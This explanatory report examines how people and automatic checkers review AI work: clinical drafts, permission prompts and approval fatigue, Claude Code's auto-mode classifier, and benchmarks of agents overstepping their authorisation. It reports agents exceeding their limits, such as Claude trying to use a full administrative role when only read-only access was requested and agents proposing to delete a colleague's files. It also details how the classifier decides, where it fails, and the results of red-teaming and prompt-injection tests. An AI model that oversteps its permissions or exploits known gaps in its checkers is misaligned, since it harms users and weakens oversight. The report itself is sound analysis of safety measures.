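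AI drafts leave things out more often than they make things up. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI tools omitted 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts of consultations and invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. But 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro in which 25 of 100 summaries had omissions and 2 had inventions. A reviewer who checks only for false statements would therefore miss the more common kind of error.

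In the direct comparisons that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, AI omitted less than clinicians did but added more unnecessary or invented detail. An AI draft may well be more complete than a note written by a clinician, but the person checking it may still have trouble noticing what is missing.

A reviewer also doesn't know why the draft was written the way it was. One of METR's tasks was to write a function that cuts a stretch of characters out of a text and treats each emoji as one character. The agent's code counts the breaks between characters, adds one to get the number of characters, and then checks whether that number is zero, which it never can be. A reviewer has to work out whether the check is a harmless leftover or a sign that the count is wrong. For an empty text the count is wrong, because it comes out as one, but the function still returns the right result. A developer who had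 written the code would probably know this already, whereas a reviewer has to trace several lines to find out. The human-written version handles empty text in its opening lines, so a reviewer doesn't have to work this out.

### When it is quicker to start again

A draft saves time only if reading and repairing it takes less time than writing from scratch. Small faults, such as a misspelt drug name, are quick to fix once someone notices them. A wrong approach is harder to fix because everything in the draft follows from it. Editing could not have turned the advice about stomach viruses into a useful reply to the parents of a child with ketoacidosis. The doctor would have spent time reading it, then had to delete it and write a new reply.

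Clinicians often replace drafts instead of repairing them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting over 16 weeks. They sent 919 replies and started 42% of them from a blank page. Of the 529 replies that began with the AI's draft, only 227 kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

In one example, a patient with norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The AI's draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician, who could see which test the sample was for, recommended waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. The clinician also sympathized with the patient about having had stomach flu. Almost none of the draft's wording remained in the final reply, although nothing in the draft was obviously false.

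Measured time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients are small or inconsistent. A New York University study found that drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, though reviewing and editing might offset that gain. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed about 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary-care doctors and tested drafts from six AI models. Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that editing a draft could take longer than writing the reply. The drafts often introduced errors, added unnecessary detail and failed to ask the follow-up questions a doctor would ask. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) adds that they often missed the clinical context.

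*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found much the same across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinical work, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly every draft needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts lightened their workload. That feeling may reflect a real benefit, since editing can be less tiring than writing from scratch, but it's a poor measure of time saved.

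### Where drafts saved time without lowering quality

AI drafting has worked better for documents with a standard form and a source that the person has to look at anyway. The largest of these studies, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), followed radiologists providing live care at a 12-hospital health system who could start from an AI-drafted report when reading an X-ray. Across 11,980 X-rays, the average time to document each one fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no difference in accuracy.

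The radiologists edited the AI's drafts rather than just approving them. Their edits amounted to about 31% of the words in the draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63% for other X-rays. They added corrections to finished reports about as often with drafts (17 times) as without (16 times). The study wasn't randomized and compared radiologists with their own earlier work, but colleagues who didn't use the drafts showed no similar gain in speed.

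Less experienced radiologists may benefit too. In a prospective study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist then checked and finalised every report before it was issued, which gave another chance to correct errors.

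The biggest time saving comes from a simulation with emergency doctors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, first without AI and then by editing AI drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Three other doctors rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been written.

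| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes beat the handwritten ones on every measure. The time saving is probably exaggerated because the doctors had written notes on the same 50 cases before a break of only an hour and may have remembered them.

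Raters judged the edited notes more concise than the AI drafts but slightly less complete and less correct. The losses may not be real, because the raters saw each draft six times, and when Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, the edited notes differed only in being more concise. There is no sign that editing made the average draft more accurate.

One AI draft contained a serious fault. It recorded that a patient had received a splint and a dressing, when the patient had received neither. Five of the six doctors deleted this, but the least experienced left it in. The drafts also had six omissions, but when the doctors wrote by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. Song and colleagues infer that the missing items weren't very important. It could also mean that the doctors would not have noticed they were missing.

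These results are consistent with the experiments with planted errors. Song's team found one fabrication in 50 drafts, whereas Biro and colleagues had put a significant error in four of 18. When serious errors are so rare in the drafts, a finished note can be good even if the person checking it would miss most of them. Having the source at hand isn't enough to prevent such misses. The translators who worked without highlights had the original text in front of them and still left in more than half of the planted errors.

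## Can a person approve every action an agent takes, or can a machine do it?

A person can click "approve" on every action an agent takes, but after a few dozen requests they catch very few of the dangerous ones. An automatic checker catches far more of the plainly dangerous commands, but it does badly when the danger depends on something the user never wrote down, such as whose files the agent is allowed to delete.

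### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt appears just before an action, so a person can stop the action before it has any effect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, reports that Claude Code showed a prompt before running a command, editing a file, or reading a file outside the folder where the session began.

The number of prompts grows with the number of steps. If the agent booking the Turin trip asked before every page, form and payment, the engineer might have to answer forty prompts. The payment prompt would show an airline and an amount, but it might not show the destination, which the agent chose thirty prompts earlier.

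When people see many similar prompts, they pay less attention to each one, a problem called approval fatigue. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described its automatic alternative in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading permission prompts, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

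The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual actions. People evidently engage more with a plan, which they see once and which covers the whole task. But they often reject a plan just because they want something different, and in the experiments on correcting plans, people who made many changes still missed most of the faults. The 39% therefore measures engagement and is weak evidence of how many faults people detect.

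### Why watching fails

Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that jumped forward about once a second and press a button whenever it made a rare double jump. They typically watched for two hours, and within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps.

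Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of attempts to understand it. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) ranks it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It appears sooner when the task is harder.

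A fall in detections can have two causes. The watcher may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or may want to be surer before pressing the button. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A watcher who catches 84% of the double jumps and wrongly presses on 16% of the single ones has a d′ of 2. If they later catch only 50% but wrongly press on only 2.3%, their d′ is still 2. They can tell the jumps apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to press. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reviews the argument that much of the decline comes from this kind of reluctance.

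Unlike a signal on Mackworth's clock, a permission prompt can't be overlooked, because the agent waits for an answer. But people nearly always say yes, and someone who has approved sixty harmless commands may still be able to recognise a dangerous one but need more convincing to refuse it.

People who stop doing a task themselves also lose track of it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applied specialists' rules, and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this out-of-the-loop problem mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working it out. Reading an approval prompt is closer to passively receiving information, because the agent has already worked out what to do.

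In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

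The trade-off was sharper in experiments that compared a machine that analyses information with one that selects the action. The figures were +0.68 and −0.90, though they come from at most six experiments. An agent that sends permission prompts is well past the point of only analysing information. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a failure would be serious. Approving an action that an agent has selected is a weak form of involvement.

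Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the analysis ranked results only by whether a difference was statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in any reasonably complex system. In the experiments that measured how people took over, the automation stopped working, whereas today's agents usually keep working after misunderstanding a task and show no sign of a problem.

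### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

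The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
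| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the classifier could each have stopped commands, together they would have stopped 943. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, the drop is about what we would expect from research on vigilance.

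Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a wrong approval. A developer who could lose their own database might read more carefully. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. Without that false-alarm rate, readers can't calculate d′ or tell whether the testers had stopped reading or had become reluctant to refuse.

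None of this is likely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Even the testers who saw the command early, when they were freshest, approved it five times out of six. The more important limitation is that every command was clearly dangerous, so a general-purpose checker could recognise the danger without knowing anything about the user.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Data from real users suggest that people may keep watching an agent after they stop reading its prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the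 agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

In Anthropic's view, experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it, letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. The technology site The Decoder was less positive about the same data, observing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, because the rate of interruption nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still had no interruption.

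Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more steering. Anthropic could not say what share of Claude's errors any of these users caught.

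Watching and interrupting works best when an error unfolds slowly. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after two minutes and lose little work, but a deletion or a payment is over before anyone can react. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of almost a million as irreversible, so a person who approved just those would read far fewer prompts.

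The agent can also stop and consult the person. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but not when it is confident and wrong.

### How an automatic checker decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, allows or blocks actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. It has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

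Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

The classifier then works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the employee wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of the 52 unwanted actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17%.

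The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive what the agent has read, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the explanations and what the agent had read, the classifier was worse at catching unwanted actions.

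Leaving information out of the classifier's input makes some mistakes harder to detect. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources and skipping reviews on shared systems. The classifier is supposed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

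When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The user normally isn't asked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if there is no user to ask.

The code editor Cursor has a similar system, which its developers Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files before deciding, since a command to run a script may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the script contains. This gives the classifier more information, but it also means that text someone has written in those files can influence its decision. No published test compares the two designs on the same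 actions.

The main attraction for users is fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. But users who relied on the prompts to follow the work now get far fewer of them. An engineer who might have noticed "Milan" while clicking through forty requests will no longer have that chance, though the trial suggests the chance was small.

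### How much gets past the classifier

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

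Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier for Anthropic by attacking it (red-teaming). Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

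Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude's resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, and it is hard to tell from this test how much the classifier added. Checking made a clearer difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer on.

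Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes personally, so those who follow the advice do their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

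Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. If an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions over a year and the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each one, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.89^20).

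Willison wanted independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection and described a kind of attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such a limit, like the payment card with only £900 on it, holds even when the checker is wrong, but it also rules out some of the work people want agents to do.

Anthropic agrees that the classifier is no substitute for careful review. Its engineers wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every command closely, though the trial suggests that few people keep doing so for long.

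### When nobody has said what is allowed

Auto mode does much worse in the independent tests because they use incomplete requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests make clear what the user wants done but not which items the agent may touch. Across 253 actions, auto mode failed to stop 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

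Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows edits inside a project without review. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic had also warned at auto mode's launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was unclear.

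In a newer study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test by running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 requests. The checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions respectively. In Codex and Qwen Code, the checker blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. No checker distinguished between the two kinds of action to a statistically significant degree.

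One user asked an agent to delete out-of-date files from a range of experiments. The agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the user didn't mention this. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker allowed it. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request. For example, one statement said that the agent could delete only files that were in the development area, belonged to Alex and were part of one named component. The researchers resubmitted the recorded actions to the same checkers.

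| | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a developer only makes a checker stricter or more lenient. The figure for Claude Code's original requests is 67% here and 54% above because its checker's verdicts varied between runs. It approved 13 of the same 24 actions the first time, 10 in another run and 16 in a third. So a person can't assume that the checker will block an action it has blocked before.

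The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When they ran all the tasks again with the scope stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. They also rarely proposed one when the original request named its target. 3% of such requests led to an unauthorised proposal in Qwen Code, and none did in the other two agents.

These results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote each statement from the same rules that defined the right answers, whereas a user has to think of the rule first. Still, a user who knows that the folder contains a colleague's files is much better placed to prevent the error than any checker. Neither study tested whether people would have caught these actions at a permission prompt. They might have recognised a colleague's name, or clicked "approve" as the testers did.

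### Errors an AI shares with its checker

A second checker helps most when it misses different dangerous actions from the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% get past both, the same as with one checker.

An agent and its checker can make the same mistakes because they may come from the same company, have been trained on similar text and read the same vague request. Qwen Code uses the same model for both roles, and its checker missed 80% of the unauthorised actions. Codex uses two different models, and its checker missed 93%. The comparison is rough because the agents proposed different actions, but it suggests that sharing a model was not the main problem.

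The checkers probably approved unauthorised actions because they lacked information. When Yang and colleagues replaced each checker with a stronger model from the same company, approvals of unauthorised actions rose slightly for Codex (from 77 to 82 out of 84) and barely changed for Qwen Code (from 25 to 26 out of 35). A stronger model still lacks information about whose files the user meant. Showing the checker the results of the agent's earlier steps didn't help overall unless someone had stated the scope. With the scope stated, those results reduced misses from 9% to 2% in a separate comparison that gave ten versions of the checker the same actions.

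With the stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, an apparent exception. But that model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tests, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. A checker can reach a high detection rate by blocking nearly everything, so its miss rate means little without its false alarm rate. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) addresses this problem with tests that keep the request and the rules the same and change only the evidence of permission, so a good checker must allow the action in some versions and block it in others.

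People and machines also make some of the same errors. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some commands looked less alarming than others. A person who reviews only the commands the classifier allows would then see the harmful ones they are least likely to catch, mixed in with many more harmless ones.

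If the classifier can't see the agent's explanations, flawed reasoning in them can't affect its decision. The classifier can still make the same mistake as the agent independently.

### When a computer can check every step

Machine checking works best in mathematics, where proofs can be checked without guessing what anyone meant. A computer can verify that each step of a proof written in Lean, a language made for this purpose, follows from the ones before. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need nearly four months to read a proof of ten million lines.

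Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how convincing it sounds. Lean checks the fiftieth step as reliably as the first, and because it doesn't interpret ordinary language, it can't misunderstand it the way a language model can.

Lean can't determine whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, lie on one line. If a file meant to prove it defined the function wrongly or excluded too many zeros, Lean would accept a flawless proof of some other statement. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, and check that the proof rests on no extra assumptions.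 Lean can list the assumptions on request. For a long proof, this takes much less reading than the proof itself.

Few everyday tasks allow this division of labour, because someone has to write down exactly what counts as success. Parts of the Turin trip come close. A simple program could check that the bookings total less than £900, that every fare is refundable and that the train or flight arrives before nine on Tuesday, and it would do this as well on the five-hundredth trip as on the first. But if the plan gave the destination as Milan, the program would approve bookings to Milan that met these conditions, so the engineer would still have to read the line of the plan that gives the destination.

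## When is checking worth its cost?

Checking an AI's work is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, outweighs the time it takes. That depends on how often the AI is wrong, what share of its errors the person catches, and how much harm an uncaught error does. A short formula combines these three factors and shows why a check that is worthwhile today may not be once the AI improves.

### The cost of a single check

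Suppose an agent has booked the trip to Turin, and the engineer can check the bookings or leave them alone. The numbers are illustrative, and all costs are in minutes of work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI's work is right | 0.9 |
| d | Detection rate, the share of errors the person catches | 0.5 |
| R | Time to check the work | 10 |
| F | Time to repair an error the person has caught | 30 |
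| L | Loss from an error that gets through | 600 |

Without a check, one trip in ten goes wrong, and each of those costs ten hours, roughly a working day in the wrong city.

cost without checking = (1 − p)L = 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes per trip

An engineer who checks spends R every time. If they notice an error, they also spend F on the repair. If they miss one, they still lose L.

cost with checking = R + (1 − p)dF + (1 − p)(1 − d)L = 10 + 1.5 + 30 = 41.5 minutes per trip

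The check saves 18.5 minutes per trip, even though the engineer misses half the errors. Comparing the two costs gives a general rule. Checking pays when

R < (1 − p) × d × (L − F)

The right-hand side is the chance that there is an error and the person catches it, multiplied by the time saved by catching it. In the example it is 28.5 minutes, so any shorter check with the same detection rate would be worth doing. Lowering either p or d enough can make the ten-minute check a waste of time.

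| | Cost without checking | Cost with a 10-minute check | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, d = 0.5 | 60 | 41.5 | 28.5 |
| p = 0.9, d = 0.136 | 60 | 62.2 | 7.8 |
| p = 0.99, d = 0.5 | 6 | 13.2 | 2.9 |

The 0.136 is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused at permission prompts. An engineer who caught only 13.6% of errors would lose slightly more time than they saved. To break even on a ten-minute check, they would have to catch at least 17.5% of the errors.

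In the last row, the AI makes a tenth as many errors, and only checks that take less than about three minutes are worth doing. That is enough time to look at the city, the date and the fare conditions but probably not to reread the whole itinerary.

The detection rate also depends on how long the person spends checking. With p at 0.9, each extra minute has to raise the detection rate by at least 1.75 percentage points to be worth the time. The first minute, spent on the city and the date, will often do that easily, but the ninth may not.

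It also helps to know which work is likely to be wrong. Suppose that 20 trips in every 100 are unusual, and the AI gets 60% of those right and 97.5% of the routine ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If every trip is checked, the average time per trip is 41.5 minutes, as before. Checking only the unusual ones lowers the average to 39.2 minutes and takes a fifth as much checking time.

### What the formula leaves out

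The formula assumes that a check never does harm, but people sometimes "correct" work that was right. In the experiment on correcting AI-written plans, people who could edit a correct alarm plan ended up with the right alarms less often than people who couldn't. If the engineer spoils one good booking in 50, and each spoiled booking wastes 600 minutes, the check loses 10.8 of the 18.5 minutes it would otherwise save. If they spoil more than about one in 30, the check wastes more time than it saves.

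Rare disasters are harder to deal with because people usually estimate L from errors they have already seen. Suppose one error in 200 wastes 2,000 hours and each of the others wastes ten hours. The true average loss is then about 1,200 minutes, twice the figure in the example, and even the engineer who catches 13.6% of errors should check. But there is a 61% chance that a record of 100 past errors contains no disaster, and someone relying on such a record would probably conclude that the check wasn't worth it. Some losses, such as a patient's death, can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

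The formula also treats each check as a separate event, which ignores that checking can keep a person's knowledge of the work fresh. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner who hands over more work when the AI does it better. Delegation reduces the learner's losses at first, but it can lower their skill, and after a certain point they may do worse than if they had never used the AI. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that delegation can also free people to acquire more valuable expertise, so including effects on skill could favour either more checking or less. Both papers are theoretical, and neither gives a number of minutes that an engineer could add to the formula.

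### OpenAI's estimate of the time saved

OpenAI has made a similar calculation with measured times. Its benchmark GDPval consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts compare an AI's finished work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated how long a task would take if a professional tried the AI once, reviewed the result and redid the whole task whenever the result wasn't good enough:

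expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the AI's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and experts preferred its work on 39% of tasks. If the professional reviews every output and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time is about 360 minutes per task, so using GPT-5 makes a professional 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Dividing the professional's time by GPT-5's, without counting review or redoing, would have made GPT-5 look 90 times as fast.

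Given the measured review time, trying an AI first saves time only if its work wins more than about 28% of comparisons. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5%, so trying it first would have slowed professionals down.

Newer models do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives that model, released in April 2026, a GDPval score of 84.9%. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. The third column below uses the 2025 formula with GPT-5.5's score, GPT-5's working time and the same review time. The fourth column shows the results for an AI whose work is always good enough.

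| Minutes per task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's work and human review | 110.2 | 113.5 | 113.5 | 113.5 |
| Redoing failures | 353.5 | 246.4 | 61.0 | 0 |
| Total | 463.7 | 359.9 | 174.5 | 113.5 |
| Speed compared with working alone | 0.87× | 1.12× | 2.3× | 3.6× |

Review takes about 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and more than 60% with GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 column is approximate, partly because its score counts ties as well as wins. Even a perfect AI would make professionals only 3.6 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output. As models improve, most of the remaining time savings can therefore come only from reviewing less.

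The GDPval formula is more favourable to checking than the trip example because it assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, so it includes no detection rate and no loss from missed errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out catastrophic mistakes. When they had experts grade a sample of GPT-5's failures, about 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. This amounts to a little under two in every 100 tasks. If reviewers missed half of these mistakes, an average loss of about 80 hours per missed mistake would cancel the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saved per task.

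Other simplifications make the AI look worse than it is. The formula doesn't count the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human professional's work, or the chance that this work is also bad. It also assumes that a professional who rejects an AI's draft starts again, when they would often repair it instead. The professionals reported their own task times, which could make the savings look too large or too small.

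AI may do worse on real work than on GDPval, because GDPval's tasks come with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data. Longer tasks are also harder. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in November 2025 data, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Anthropic halved its productivity forecasts because it had started to count failures.

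Difficult tasks tend to offer the largest savings and to need the most checking. Anthropic's Peter McCrory made this point in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but the overview's value depends on whether the user has the expertise to evaluate it.

### Choosing who handles each case

Besides deciding when a person should check the AI's work, an organisation can choose case by case whether the AI or a person does the work. One simple rule is for the AI to hand a person every case where its confidence is low, but this doesn't account for whether the person would do any better.

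Learning to defer is a way of training a model to consider a person's ability when deciding which cases to pass to them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, credits the idea to David Madras and colleagues. The model trains on past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer. For each new case, it compares its own expected loss with the person's expected loss plus the cost of their time. It passes the case on if the person's total is lower. Training doesn't penalise the model for how it would have answered the cases it passes on, so it can specialise in the rest.

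Suppose a company has to classify 300 receipts, 100 of each of three kinds. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the person's time.

| Receipts classified correctly | AI alone | Person alone | AI passes on what it is unsure of | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 98 | 95 | 98 (AI) | 98 (AI) |
| Handwritten | 70 | 90 | 90 (person) | 90 (person) |
| In a foreign language | 70 | 60 | 60 (person) | 70 (AI) |
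| Total | 238 | 245 | 248 | 258 |

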